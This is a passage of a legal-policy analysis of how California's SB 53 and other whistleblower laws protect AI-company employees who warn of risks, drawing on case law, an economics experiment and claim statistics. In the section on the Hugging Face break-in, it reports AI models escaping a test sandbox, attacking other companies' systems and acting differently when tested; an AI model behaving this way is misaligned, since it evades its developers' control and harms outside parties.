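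Likelihood is the hardest factor. In its 2010 ruling, the Federal Circuit said that earlier cases had depended on whether the harm had already happened or was "likely to result in the reasonably foreseeable future". Few people would call a 0.5% chance likely. If a California judge adopted that language without qualification, the evaluator in the example could lose.

She would have two good answers. One is that federal law covers some warnings about rare disasters. According to a Senate report quoted in the 2008 ruling, the law would protect a nuclear engineer who alleged that a reactor's cooling system was inadequate, but not an employee who complained that the Environmental Protection Agency was doing too little for the environment. An inadequate cooling system is a present defect, even if the chance of a disaster in any one year is small. The evaluator should likewise describe the faulty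 safeguard as the danger and the deaths as a possible result.

The 2010 ruling also cites a case in which an employee of an agency that transported nuclear weapons objected to a plan to give safety management to less qualified staff. Although the plan had not yet taken effect, the court held that the complaint was detailed enough for the Merit Systems Protection Board to hear, which is weaker than a final win. An administrative judge reached a similar result in the Board's *Aquino v. Department of Homeland Security*, finding that an employee had disclosed a substantial and specific danger by objecting to the removal of queue barriers from a security checkpoint.

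She can also answer that California wrote its own definition in SB 53, under which the danger results from a risk that need only be foreseeable and material. A judge who also required the deaths to be likely would make that definition almost useless.

The same point complicates a comparison with Grassley's federal bill, which uses the older phrase "substantial and specific danger". Sayidali and colleagues call the federal approach "considerably broader" than SB 53. The bill is broader about the size of the harm, since it sets no minimum number of deaths, but it might be stricter about likelihood if judges applied *Chambers* closely. The federal bill would better protect an evaluator who expected a model to injure three people, while SB 53 might better protect one who feared a 0.5% chance of mass deaths.

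### An employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in

In summer 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Even an employee who had foreseen the break-in might not have met SB 53's standard.

Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, says in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that one focus of the job was anticipating what would happen when models could cheat their way through the infrastructure they ran on. Anthropic also had a warning in April, when a researcher challenged an early version of its Mythos model to get out of an isolated system and the model went further than the researcher had asked.

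Part of the belief required by SB 53's danger clause would have been fairly easy to support, because the employee would have expected the models to evade their developer's control and carry out an unauthorised cyberattack.

No injuries from the break-in have been reported, so an employee who had predicted exactly what happened would have predicted a harm too small to report under the danger clause. She would also have needed reasonable grounds to believe that there was a material risk of something much worse, such as an attack that shut down a hospital network and killed more than 50 patients. She could have pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. That would have been evidence that an attack was possible, but she would still have needed a reason to think it might reach a hospital.

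An employee who predicted events less accurately could have had more protection under SB 53 if she had wrongly but reasonably expected a mass-casualty attack.

State officials have also discussed whether OpenAI had to report the incident. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told lawmakers in August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan chairs the committee that held the hearing, and her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) says this is unclear. Neither view determines what an employee could have reported beforehand, because the company's duty applies to critical safety incidents, most of which require actual harm, whereas the employee's protection depends on a risk.

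KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion applies to only one type of critical safety incident, a model that deceives its developer, and only when the test was designed to produce deception. The definition of catastrophic risk has no exception for tests, so the employee could have warned about what might happen during one.

As with other warnings, her safest choice would have been to report a violation of SB 53, if she had evidence of one. She would have had such evidence if, for example, OpenAI had promised in its safety framework to isolate models during such tests and she knew the isolation was faulty.

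### Grounds for an early warning

Test results are usually the best evidence an evaluator can have, but they support some parts of her belief better than others. In the invented example, she could estimate how often the safeguard fails by testing it many times, but she can't test how often a failure would kill more than 50 people.

Even the part she can test will remain uncertain. Suppose she runs 100 independent tests and the safeguard fails in three. Her best estimate is a 3% failure rate, but the true rate could easily be 1% or 8%. Passing every test wouldn't show that the safeguard is reliable either, because a safeguard with a 3% failure rate would pass all 100 about 5% of the time. The company therefore could not prove that her fear was unreasonable just by pointing to 100 passed tests, especially if people will use the model millions of times.

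If she has already seen the safeguard fail, and the logs give her good reason to think it will almost certainly fail in ordinary use, the 10% in the example becomes nearly 100%, and the joint probability rises from 0.5% to about 5%.

The company's own risk thresholds can help with the part she can't test. Suppose its framework says that a model with a certain hacking ability could cause catastrophic harm and must not run without extra protection. If her results show that a model has that ability and the protection is missing, she can rely on the company's judgment about how bad the consequences could be. Chambers benefited from a similar admission. Her supervisor had acknowledged that changes in police staffing could affect traffic safety, and the Federal Circuit mentioned this when it found her belief reasonable. (It also gave weight to her expertise.)

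Thresholds can also weaken an employee's case. If the model scored well below the company's limit, she would need to explain why the limit was wrong or the test unreliable. She might have a good explanation, for example that the model behaved differently when it detected that it was being tested. But an unsupported opinion that the company should have set a lower limit would look like a policy disagreement.

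Agreement among colleagues helps show that a belief is reasonable if they have seen the same evidence. If two other evaluators read the logs and independently reach the same conclusion, it is much harder to call her belief unreasonable, although the court in White's case held that agreement alone is not enough. General alarm about AI helps less. Mission Local reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development. The letter may show that concern about AI is common among people who build it, but it is not evidence that a particular safeguard will fail.

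Earlier incidents that the employee knows about may be more persuasive. According to Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident, not disclosed by the company, in which AI agents hijacked a German website. An employee who knew about it would have had much better grounds in June for predicting another attack than a colleague who did not.

### When the company controls the information

An employee may lack good grounds because her employer has not let her see the evidence. She may know that one safeguard failed without knowing whether a second one would have caught the problem.

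Outside investigators faced similar limits after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI gave researchers from the AI research groups METR and Redwood Research access to records from 18 days in June and July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that the researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. An employee on an unrelated team might have had even less information.

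The disinterested observer test helps the whistleblower somewhat, because it excludes facts she could not readily have found out. If the company kept a second safeguard secret from her, revealing it at trial should not make her belief unreasonable.

This gives a company a good reason to explain its precautions to staff, because an employee who knows about them is less likely to raise a false alarm. LawAI makes a similar point about incidents that developers must report within 24 hours. Employees have less reason to contact the attorney general if the company tells them it has reported the incident.

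Under this test, a court can excuse the evaluator for not knowing about a second safeguard, but she still needs evidence that a failure of the first could kill more than 50 people. If the company restricts that evidence to a few senior staff, everyone else may have only a suspicion.

### When experts disagree

Experts disagree widely about the risks of AI, so a company that punishes an employee for a warning will probably find a respected expert to testify that her fears were exaggerated.

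Such testimony should not be enough to defeat her claim. The test is whether a reasonable person could have held her belief, and reasonable people can reach different conclusions from the same evidence. If two of five qualified evaluators who read her logs judged the risk material and three did not, a jury could find both opinions reasonable. The 2008 *Chambers* ruling also prevents an employer from dismissing a warning about danger just because it concerns a debatable policy.

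The Chambers case involved a disagreement of this kind. When it returned to the Merit Systems Protection Board, only two members decided it. One thought some of her statements to the newspaper, including the one about traffic accidents, disclosed a substantial and specific danger, while the other thought none did. The Federal Circuit agreed with the first member about the traffic statement. An employee can therefore win even when experienced decision-makers disagree about her warning, but she can hardly predict that result when she gives it.

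Expert disagreement weakens an evaluator's claim to a reasonable belief more when it concerns the facts of her test. If every engineer who examined her logs found the same software fault, a distinguished professor's general fear of AI would not make the evaluator's interpretation reasonable. Disagreement also counts for more when it comes from experts who have answered her argument, so objections from three colleagues who reran the test are stronger evidence against her than objections from thirty who simply think AI is safe.

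What experts consider reasonable can also change quickly. In 2024, eight members of Congress from California called the concerns behind SB 1047 "hypothetical", and some technology leaders called them "science fiction", according to Mission Local. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) described how once-hypothetical risks had become "serious, documented concerns". An employee who warns now that a model might break into another company can point to real cases, whereas in 2024 the same warning would have had to rely largely on theory.

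This doesn't make every new warning reasonable. The recent incidents show that models can escape from test environments and attack other companies, but they provide much less evidence about whether such an attack would kill more than 50 people. Experts can still disagree about that without either side making an obvious mistake.

### Uncertainty about the threshold

LawAI worries that SB 53 will deter whistleblowers because AI risks are new and their exact harm is "extremely difficult to determine". In the same analysis, LawAI says that "reasonable cause to believe" is generally considered favourable to whistleblowers and encourages them to speak before harm occurs. Both can be true, because the standard allows an employee to be uncertain, but she may still stay silent if she does not know whether it allows her kind of uncertainty.

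The threshold is a little less harsh than LawAI's example of a risk of 49 deaths suggests, because employees seldom have reason to predict an exact number. Suppose an evaluator thinks an incident would most likely kill 20 people but sees a 10% chance that it would kill more than 50. She can report the worse outcome if the overall risk of it is material. The threshold is a firm barrier mainly when something limits the harm, for example if a model controls equipment in a building where only 40 people work.

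Even so, LawAI's concern is justified. The evaluator in the invented example has made a careful estimate and still can't know whether a court would call 0.5% material. A lawyer could tell her that she has a good argument, but not that she would win. She might reasonably decide not to risk her job on that advice.

A good-faith standard would solve only part of this problem. It would help an employee who was convinced, on poor grounds, that the risk was catastrophic. An employee who honestly said, "I have no idea how many people this could hurt," would still fail the test, because she would not believe that the risk met the definition. A clearer or lower threshold would help both employees.

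In December 2026, Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1 in California. The bill would reduce the casualty threshold from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). If the evaluator thought that a failed safeguard had a 40% chance of killing or seriously injuring at least one person, the joint probability in her example would rise from 0.5% to 4%. The estimate would also be easier to defend, because she would no longer have to explain why an accident would become a disaster.

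Bauer-Kahan's office says the bill would also strengthen whistleblower protections. The lower threshold would help employees only if it applied to the Labor Code, which has its own copy of the definition of catastrophic risk. If lawmakers changed only the definition in the rules for companies, an employee could still need reasonable cause to believe that more than 50 people were at risk.

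## Whether a lower standard brings more false reports

If the law protected employees with weaker evidence, companies and regulators would probably receive more reports that turn out to be wrong. Many would be honest mistakes, but others might be lies told by poor performers who hope a report will save their jobs.

Workplace records seldom show how many reports are lies, and they can't show how much wrongdoing went unreported. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) avoids both problems with an experiment in which the researchers could see every act of misconduct and every false report.

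### Employers, employees and prosecutors in a laboratory

The economists recruited 648 people, nearly all students at the University of Hamburg. In each of 30 rounds, a computer sorted them into new groups of four, each with an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a bystander.

The employer first chose whether to misbehave. Misconduct earned the employer 50 points but brought a fine of 60 if the prosecutor discovered it. The bystander lost 70 points if the misconduct went undetected and 50 if it was detected. The employee decided whether to report if the employer had misbehaved, and whether to report if the employer had not. The prosecutor saw only whether the employee had reported, and could then pay for an investigation that always revealed the truth.

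Finally, the employer could fire the employee, who then lost a wage of 40 points. Half of the employees were weak performers, who produced 30 points for the employer, and half were strong performers, who produced 80. A replacement produced 70. Employers therefore gained points by firing weak performers, but lost points if they fired strong ones in revenge for a report.

The instructions did not use words such as "illegal". Employers chose between "circle" and "triangle", and everyone knew that a fictitious law forbade triangle because it hurt the bystander. Participants earned €21 on average, including €12 for turning up.

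Each participant played under only one set of rules. *Whistle-Blower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, called protection "belief-based" if an employee could get it without proving misconduct, and "fact-based" if an investigation had to confirm the misconduct first. The table combines results from both versions. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for weak performers or their employers, and the second is for strong performers or their employers.

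| When the employer could not fire the employee | Employees who reported real misconduct | Employees who made a false report when there was none | Reports that were true | Reports the prosecutor investigated | Employers who misbehaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 76%, 64% | 23%, 14% | 71% | 93% | 38%, 42% |
| After any report (belief-based) | 97%, 89% | 81%, 38% | 58% | 65% | 39%, 56% |
| After a report that the prosecutor investigated (belief-based) | 90%, 81% | 72%, 27% | 54% | 79% | 31%, 56% |
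| After an investigation confirmed the report (fact-based) | 92%, 80% | 19%, 5% | 76% | 79% | 20%, 46% |

Protecting every report led employees to report much more of the real misconduct, but false reports rose even more. Prosecutors investigated fewer reports, and the share of misconduct that went undetected rose from 29% to 38%. Employers did not behave any better. (The increase in misconduct among employers of strong performers was not statistically significant.)

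The fact-based rule kept about three-quarters of the gain in true reports among weak performers and two-thirds among strong ones, and it removed most of the false reports. Employers of weak performers misbehaved about half as often under this rule as when any report earned protection, but their rate of misbehavior did not differ significantly from the rate with no protection.

### Why prosecutors investigated less

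The prosecutor's payoffs explain part of the result. An investigation left the prosecutor 10 points better off if there was misconduct and 20 points worse off if there was none. A prosecutor who cared only about points should therefore have investigated when the chance of misconduct was above two-thirds.

Without protection, 71% of reports were true, just above that level. When any report earned protection, only 58% were true, so a selfish prosecutor had good reason to ignore them. Prosecutors who investigated anyway may have wanted to help the bystander. People who gave more away in a sharing game at the end of the session had also been more likely to investigate reports.

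Critics of lenient standards worry that false reports will make each report less informative, so investigators will act on fewer of them. Employers would then have less reason to fear a report, even though employees send more.

But false reports can't be the whole explanation. Under the fact-based rule, 76% of reports were true, a higher share than without any protection, yet prosecutors investigated only 79% of reports, compared with 93% without protection. They also investigated 79% under the intermediate rule, when barely half of the reports were true. Mechtenberg and colleagues suggest that prosecutors may have underestimated how informative reports were once employees had protection. The researchers had blamed false reports for the weaker response in 2017, but in 2020 they concluded that there were other causes too, and they dropped the labels "belief-based" and "fact-based".

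If investigators distrust whistleblowers simply because the law protects them, a stricter standard will restore only some of that trust. Showing investigators how often past reports were right might help more.

Two variations of the experiment also weaken the case against lenient protection. The economists removed the main reason to fire weak performers by making their replacements no more productive. When any report earned protection, false reports still rose from about 5% to 61% among weak performers and 48% among strong ones. Prosecutors again investigated only 65% of reports. But this time misconduct fell from 50% to 32% among employers of weak performers, so protection deterred some wrongdoing despite the false reports.

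The other variation, in the 2017 version, made investigations unreliable. When investigations missed 30% of real misconduct, employers misbehaved more often than under the original fact-based rule, and no less often than when any report earned protection. The advantage of requiring proof therefore seems to depend on whether investigators can find the truth. With the evaluator's ambiguous logs, they might not be able to, even after several reruns.

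### Lies and mistakes

The experiment can't settle whether the law should require an honest belief or a reasonable one. Employees in the laboratory always knew whether the employer had misbehaved, so every false report was a lie. Both standards deny protection to liars. They differ over people who are sincerely wrong for poor reasons, and the experiment included nobody like that.

"Belief-based" protection was also more lenient than any standard in the state AI laws, because it covered employees who knew their reports were false. Even Michigan's and Connecticut's general statutes exclude those employees. Mechtenberg and colleagues meant this rule to represent the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's reasonable-belief test, assuming that nobody could prove a false report was unreasonable. That assumption is too strong for an evaluator whose logs, messages and reruns a court can examine, but it is more plausible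 for allegations that leave no records. The fact-based rule resembles New York's old requirement of an actual violation.

The experiment also set no penalty for lying, and a lie could save a wage worth less than €3. Real employees who lie risk their reputations and future jobs, so the economists expect fewer false reports outside the laboratory. Concern for the employer did little to stop the lies, however. In another variation, the employer lost 10 points for each investigation, whether guilty or not, and employees made about as many false reports as before.

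The experiment is best read as evidence about what happens if courts can't tell liars from sincere employees. That could be a bigger problem under an honest-belief standard than under a reasonableness test, because a judge can't reject a sincere-sounding claim just for having poor grounds. The standard's effect would depend on how well jurors detect lies, which the experiment didn't test because the participants playing prosecutors had no chance to detect them.

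### Reports that nobody can verify

Acting on every report can also do harm, for a reason that has nothing to do with false ones. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, modelled a regulator, a boss who may be misbehaving, and an employee who knows the truth but can't prove it. Their argument has four steps:

1. The boss threatens to punish the employee if the regulator investigates.
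2. If the regulator investigates only after a report, any investigation reveals that the employee spoke.
3. The employee expects to be punished and stays silent, so the regulator learns nothing.
4. The regulator can get information again by sometimes investigating without a report and sometimes not acting on one. The boss then can't aim the threat so precisely at employees who speak.

Suppose a boss thinks there is a 10% chance that the employee has reported something. If the regulator investigates after every report and at no other time, an investigation makes the boss certain. If instead it investigates after 80% of reports and in 20% of the cases without one, the chance that an investigation followed a report is:

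(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 31%

The boss can still suspect the employee, but will probably be wrong. The drawback is that the regulator ignores some true reports and inspects some innocent bosses.

This does not justify the prosecutors' ignoring reports in the experiment. When any report earned protection, the employer could not fire the employee who made it, so ignoring reports protected nobody. The model applies where legal protection is missing or unreliable, as it is for someone who uses SB 53's anonymous channel in good faith but without reasonable cause. An AI company could help such a person by checking randomly chosen test logs every month, so that the evaluator's manager would learn much less from seeing an engineer open her logs.

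A low number of reports is also hard to interpret in the model, since employees may be silent because nothing is wrong or because the threats are working. Chassang and Padró i Miquel argue that a regulator can still learn from unverifiable reports if it accounts for how its own policy changes what employees are willing to say.

### When more false reports are worth having

A lower standard can make the average report less reliable and still be worthwhile. In a hypothetical example, employees at several AI companies send 100 internal reports a year under a reasonable-belief standard, and 40 are right. Lawmakers then protect any honest belief, and employees send another 100 reports, of which 10 are right. The share of reports that are right falls from 40% to 25%, but the companies receive 10 more correct reports.

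| | Reasonable belief | Honest belief |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 100 | 200 |
| True reports | 40 | 50 |
| Share that are true | 40% | 25% |
| Cost of checking all of them at $20,000 each | $2 million | $4 million |

The companies spend an extra $2 million on checks and find 10 more problems. If missing each problem would have cost $1 million, they avoid $10 million in damage. The change would pay for itself as long as a missed problem costs more than $200,000, which is 10 times the cost of a check.

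The figure that matters in this calculation is the share of additional reports that are true, which is 10%. Opponents could cite the rise in wrong reports from 60% to 75% of the total, but that rise alone doesn't show whether the additional reports are worth checking.

The result changes if the companies don't check every report. Suppose they can make only 100 checks and choose reports at random. They would find 25 problems, compared with 40 before. They would have to check 160 of the 200 reports to find 40 again. If their response rate fell from 93% of reports to 65%, as it did in the experiment, they would find 32 or 33 problems instead of about 37, despite making more checks.

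Companies can avoid most of this loss by checking the reports with the best evidence first. An evaluator who attaches her logs should not wait behind a colleague who has only heard a rumour. A standard that accepts weak evidence therefore works much better if the reporting form asks what the employee saw, what she inferred and what she could not check.

If the attorney general's investigation of an external report cost $500,000, checking the additional 100 reports would cost $50 million and prevent the same $10 million in damage. The lower standard would then be worthwhile only if a missed problem cost more than $5 million. Some AI dangers would do far more damage than that, but a late filing would usually do less. The example leaves out the harm to colleagues who come under suspicion, which is greater when the accusation reaches a prosecutor.

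### What hotline figures can show

Ideally, lawmakers would replace these invented numbers with records from before and after a change in the law. Britain's 2013 reform and Illinois's 2025 amendment both changed the belief standard, but other rules changed around the same time. Britain removed its good faith requirement on the same day that it added a public-interest test, and a month later it began charging people to bring employment claims. When Illinois adopted "good faith belief", it also began protecting internal reports and offered larger remedies. Any of these changes could have affected the number of claims. Court claims also record alleged retaliation rather than false reports, and a claim can fail even though the original warning was true.

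NAVEX, which sells reporting software, has a database of company hotline reports that covered 4,052 organisations and 2.37 million reports in 2025, according to *Whistleblowing* (2026), a summary on TheCorporateCounsel.net. The median organisation received 1.65 reports per 100 employees, a record and nearly 5% more than in the previous two years. Over the same period, substantiation rates (the share of reports that investigators confirm) "moderated slightly", according to NAVEX's *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Executive Summary and Regional Data Highlights* (2026).

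A rise in reports and a slight fall in the confirmation rate would fit the theory that extra reports are weaker. But these hotlines take complaints about everything from rudeness to fraud, in many countries, and no single change in the law explains the trend. The fall was also small. If reports had risen by 5% and all the extra ones were false, a confirmation rate of 40% would have dropped only to about 38%.

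An unconfirmed report may still be true. Investigators may lack documents or witnesses, or may not look very hard. Companies confirmed only 18% of the retaliation complaints they received in 2024, according to NAVEX data in JD Supra's *Signals Show Heightened Stress on Workplace Cultures*. Some of those employees were surely wrong about why their managers had treated them badly, but motives are hard to prove, and a company has an interest in finding that its managers did nothing unlawful. The article treats regional differences in the figures as a sign of gaps in investigations.

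A report by Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC (2025), suggests that a company's own practices matter a great deal. ASIC found large differences between companies in how many reports they substantiated and how long they took to investigate. The legal standard is unlikely to explain these differences, because Australia's corporate whistleblower law sets a single belief standard, "reasonable grounds to suspect". Companies with more developed whistleblower programs generally received more reports per employee. Of the companies surveyed, 14% had not made anyone responsible for protecting whistleblowers, and 58% had not asked employees in the past year for their views on the program or on speaking up.

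The belief standard may still affect how many reports are false, but these figures suggest that an AI company that confirms only a small share of reports should examine its investigators' work before it blames the employees who report.

### The figures California will publish

California will soon begin publishing information specifically about AI whistleblowers. Under SB 53, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the attorney general to report every year on the disclosures that covered employees make under the act. The first report is due to the governor and the legislature on January 1, 2027, according to the state's official list, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

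The attorney general must combine the information and remove anything that identifies an employee. The report must also leave out details that would compromise public safety, national security, or a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. SB 53 exempts the original disclosures from public records requests, so these yearly summaries may be the only official account of them that outsiders see.

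The duty covers only disclosures that the attorney general has reviewed since the last report. An evaluator's warning to her manager or to a federal agency would not appear in the figures unless it also reached the attorney general. Most reports made through the companies' anonymous channels would not appear either. The figures will therefore come almost entirely from the route where protection requires reasonable cause, so they can't show whether the good-faith standard produces more false reports inside companies.

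The act doesn't require the attorney general to say how many disclosures were true, or even to give a total, although the phrase "aggregated information" suggests one. A useful report would separate disclosures about suspected violations from those about dangers, and give the numbers that investigators confirmed, disproved or could not resolve. If only a few employees came forward, that much detail might help a company guess who they were, so the first reports may have to be vague.

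Large developers will have the missing information. SB 53 requires them to share anonymous reports and their responses with officers and directors every quarter. Lawmakers could also require each company to send the attorney general yearly totals from its reporting channel, including how many reports it checked and how many it confirmed. The attorney general could then publish a combined figure and compare it with the figure for external disclosures. Because the totals would rely on the companies' own investigations, the attorney general would also need the power to inspect a sample of rejected reports.

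## Whether the wording changes what employees do and whether they win

Supporters of an honest-belief standard expect it to help employees win and so encourage others to report. How much it could help depends on how often employees lose because of what they believed, which seldom happens in the most detailed American data. Far more lose because they miss a deadline, sue under a law that doesn't cover their case, or fail to prove that their report led to the punishment.

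### Why Sarbanes-Oxley claims failed

In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), law professor Moberly examined every Labor Department decision on a Sarbanes-Oxley retaliation claim in the law's first three years. Moberly obtained over 700 decisions through freedom of information requests, so the study isn't limited to published decisions.

OSHA investigates these claims first, and an administrative law judge can then consider the case again from the start. OSHA decided 361 cases and found for the employee in 13, or 3.6%. Judges decided 93 and found for the employee in six, or 6.5%. The table gives the main reasons employees lost. Its percentages add up to more than 100 because many decisions gave several reasons.

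| Reason the employee lost | OSHA (324 losses) | Judges (83 losses) |
|---|---|---|
| No reasonable belief | 6% | 14% |
| Report not about wrongdoing the law covers | 18% | 24% |
| Complaint filed too late | 19% | 34% |
| Employer not covered | 15% | 29% |
| Report not shown to be a contributing factor | 35% | 22% |
| Employer proved it would have done the same anyway | 12% | 14% |

If an honest-belief standard had turned every loss on belief into a win, employees' win rate would have risen from 3.6% to 8.6% at OSHA and from 6.5% to 19% before the judges. The real gain would have been smaller, because some of these employees had other problems with their cases and some may not have been sincere. Even so, the gain before the judges might have been worthwhile.

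The count of employees who lost over belief may also be too low. Moberly treats the judge's decision in *Allen*, the funeral company case, as about what the law covers, but the appeals court later treated the case as about belief. Some employees in the table's second row may likewise have lost because their belief that they were reporting fraud was judged unreasonable.

Causation was a bigger obstacle, although the law's wording on it favours employees. It was the only issue left in 121 OSHA cases, and employees won 13 of them. In 37 of those cases, OSHA reached the stage where the employer needed clear and convincing evidence, and the employer still won 24. Moberly concluded that OSHA had tended to misapply the burden of proof. A more generous belief standard could disappoint lawmakers in the same way if investigators don't apply it as written.

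Win rates also leave out settlements. Employees settled 57 of the 491 cases filed with OSHA and withdrew 72. If settlements count as successes, employees succeeded at that stage in about 14% of all cases filed. Moberly warned that the data can't show whether employees had brought good or bad cases.

The rate did not improve over the following years. By the end of June 2010, the Labor Department had upheld 25 claims and dismissed 1,066 (Center for Public Integrity, 2010). Gitau and colleagues note that many early claims failed because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a public company, a gap that Congress closed in 2010. The Review Board read the law more generously in *Sylvester* in 2011, so employees who sue today may do better than these figures suggest.

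### Two lenient states with opposite results

Modesitt's *Why Whistleblowers Lose* (2013) looked at claims under state law, where Modesitt expected employees to do much better. Modesitt sampled 34 opinions from the first three months of 2012 in a commercial database. Most came from appeals courts, and Modesitt does not present them as representative.

Employees had won on the merits in three of the 34 cases, or 9%. Causation was again the main problem. Trial courts ruled against the employee on causation in 13 of the 15 cases where it was an issue, every time without a trial. Modesitt thought that in six of those 13 the judge had settled factual disputes that belonged to a jury. One was *Vanderlaan v. Michigan Medical*, in which a man lost his job shortly after he questioned a clinic's billing. The appeals court held that the timing alone could not establish causation.

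Modesitt did not count losses on belief separately, but the sample includes Michigan and Connecticut, whose general statutes exclude only reports the employee knows to be false. All six Michigan employees in the sample lost on causation in the trial court, and an appeals court revived only one of their claims. In the opinions Modesitt read, one of the five Connecticut employees had won, three had defeated attempts to end their cases early, and an appeals court had revived the fifth employee's claim.

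The comparison is rough because some of these employees may have sued under other laws, and most of the Connecticut opinions came from an earlier stage of litigation. But if the belief standard decided many cases, two states with nearly the same standard should not have produced such different results.

One employee in the sample did lose because of what she believed, and even an honest-belief standard would not have protected her. In *Ainsworth v. Newmont Mining*, she told Nevada's environmental regulator that construction of a tank had begun. She didn't know that the company had to file its plans first, so she revealed a violation by accident. She said the company fired her for it. The Nevada Supreme Court held that the law protects only employees who decide to expose illegal or unsafe practices. Grassley's federal bill would cover an AI employee in the same position, because the information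 she reported would be accurate.

Employees who reach a jury do much better. In an earlier study of California verdicts, cited by both Moberly and Modesitt, whistleblowers won 63% of their trials. Those cases were probably stronger than average. Still, an honest-belief standard could help employees more than the small number of cases lost on belief suggests, because judges find it harder to reject a claim before trial when the question is whether the employee was sincere. It would help only employees who also have enough evidence of causation to reach trial.

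### What British tribunal figures can show

Britain has many more recent cases, but the research on them contains little about belief. *Making whistleblowing work for society* (Vandekerckhove and William, 2020) covers 603 whistleblowing cases that reached at least a preliminary hearing in England and Wales between 2015 and 2018. About 12% succeeded. Some employees lost even though the tribunal accepted that they had made a protected disclosure, so they had met the belief standard and failed on something else.

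Having a lawyer may matter more than the wording. In 2018, almost half of the whistleblowers represented themselves and about a third had a lawyer, while employers nearly always had one.

Other British figures differ widely because they count different things. England (2023), in *The truth about whistleblowing cases success rates at hearing*, explains that a widely quoted 3% success rate is a share of all claims, about two-thirds of which probably settle. Another 10% of claims fail at a hearing, so employees win roughly a quarter of the cases that reach one. Grant Thornton's *Understanding the Effectiveness of the Whistleblowing Framework in Great Britain* (2025), a study for the British government, classed 38% of outcomes as favourable to the employee, compared with 42% for employment claims in general. Most of that 38% are probably settlements.

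The newest figure comes from *More whistleblowing claims zero success*, an article by the law firm Halborns, which reports that none of 519 whistleblowing cases succeeded in the second quarter of the 2025–26 financial year. If the true success rate were still 3%, about 16 cases should have succeeded, and the chance of none succeeding would be less than one in a million. A change in how officials record outcomes is a likelier explanation than a sudden collapse in the success rate. A lawyer at the firm blames low success rates on employees labelling claims as whistleblowing without understanding the legal test.

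Grant Thornton used an AI model to extract information from six years of published judgments, but the results were too inaccurate, so it dropped that part of its analysis. A careful reading of the same judgments could still show how many employees lost because their belief was unreasonable.

No study appears to isolate how the belief standard affects who wins. Existing research suggests a limit to that effect, because an employee who meets any belief standard must still prove causation. Elena Bibescu's unfair dismissal claim in Britain failed on causation, although the first tribunal had made no finding on her belief, as BCLP's *Whistleblowing who decides what's in the public interest* points out.

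### Disputes at AI companies

Few AI employees have taken safety-related retaliation claims to court, so there is little to compare with these figures. One of them, Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued in federal court in California on November 21, 2025. Gruendel says he warned executives that the robots were powerful enough "to fracture a human skull" (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired after warning*). His lawyers say the company fired him in September, days after his "most direct and documented safety complaints" (OODA Loop, *Figure AI sued by whistleblower*). The reports of the filing do not describe a ruling on these allegations or a dispute over what he believed.

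SB 53 would not help Gruendel. It took effect after he lost his job, and a robot that might fracture one person's skull is far from a catastrophic risk. To use section 1102.5, California's general statute, he would need reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking a rule, for example one on workplace safety. His expertise should make it easier to show that he had good grounds for fearing an injury, but he would still have to identify a rule that he reasonably believed the company was breaking.

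The written complaints would help him prove his belief, because they record what he knew at the time, and causation, because they show when the company found out. A gap of a few days is useful evidence under California's contributing-factor test, although it was not enough for the employee in *Vanderlaan*.

A dispute at OpenAI that became public in 2026 is also about causation. Sayidali and colleagues write that the company fired a senior safety executive in January, within weeks of her objections to a risky product launch and her warnings about child safety. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. If she sued, a court might readily accept that her concerns were reasonable, but she would still have to show that raising them contributed to her dismissal.

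Gitau and colleagues propose a change to Grassley's bill that addresses this problem. If an employer punished someone within 90 days of a report, the law would presume that the report was the reason, and the employer would have to rebut that. Judging by past cases, this might help more employees than replacing "reasonable belief" with "good faith" would.

### When a company promises more than the law

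An employee at an AI company is more likely to have read its reporting policy than section 1107.1. If the company promises not to punish anyone who raises a concern "in good faith", she may assume that sincerity is enough. That promise would be broader than California's statute.

Grant Thornton describes the same problem in Britain as an "expectation gap". Employers there often invite a wider range of concerns than the law protects, which helps them find problems early. Employees can then discover, after their employer has punished them, that the law did not protect their report.

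Whether an employee can enforce the company's promise depends partly on how the company wrote it. American judges sometimes treat a clear promise in a staff policy as part of the employment contract. To avoid this, many employers state that their policies are not contracts and may change at any time. An employee who won a contract claim would probably recover lost pay but not the attorney's fees that SB 53 allows. A policy that demands a "reasonable belief" would add little in California, because it would mostly repeat what the statute requires.

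A large developer could strengthen its promise by putting it in its published safety framework, because breaking the promise could then violate SB 53. The attorney general, not the employee, would enforce the law. But a colleague who reported the broken promise would be reporting a suspected violation of SB 53, and she could sue if the company punished her for that. The company might reply that a promise about staff discipline is not really part of a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

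The promise can also serve as evidence. Suppose the policy invites employees to report suspicions, and a manager then writes that he demoted the evaluator for raising an alarm without proof. He has admitted that the report contributed to the demotion, and he has contradicted the company's policy. His statement would make her claim under SB 53 much stronger if she had reasonable cause, but if she had only an honest belief, she would have to rely on the promise itself.

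### Whether employees would respond to a different standard

A belief standard can encourage reports only if employees know about it or ask someone who does. No one appears to have published a survey of AI employees on which standard they think protects them, or whether a different one would change their decision to report.

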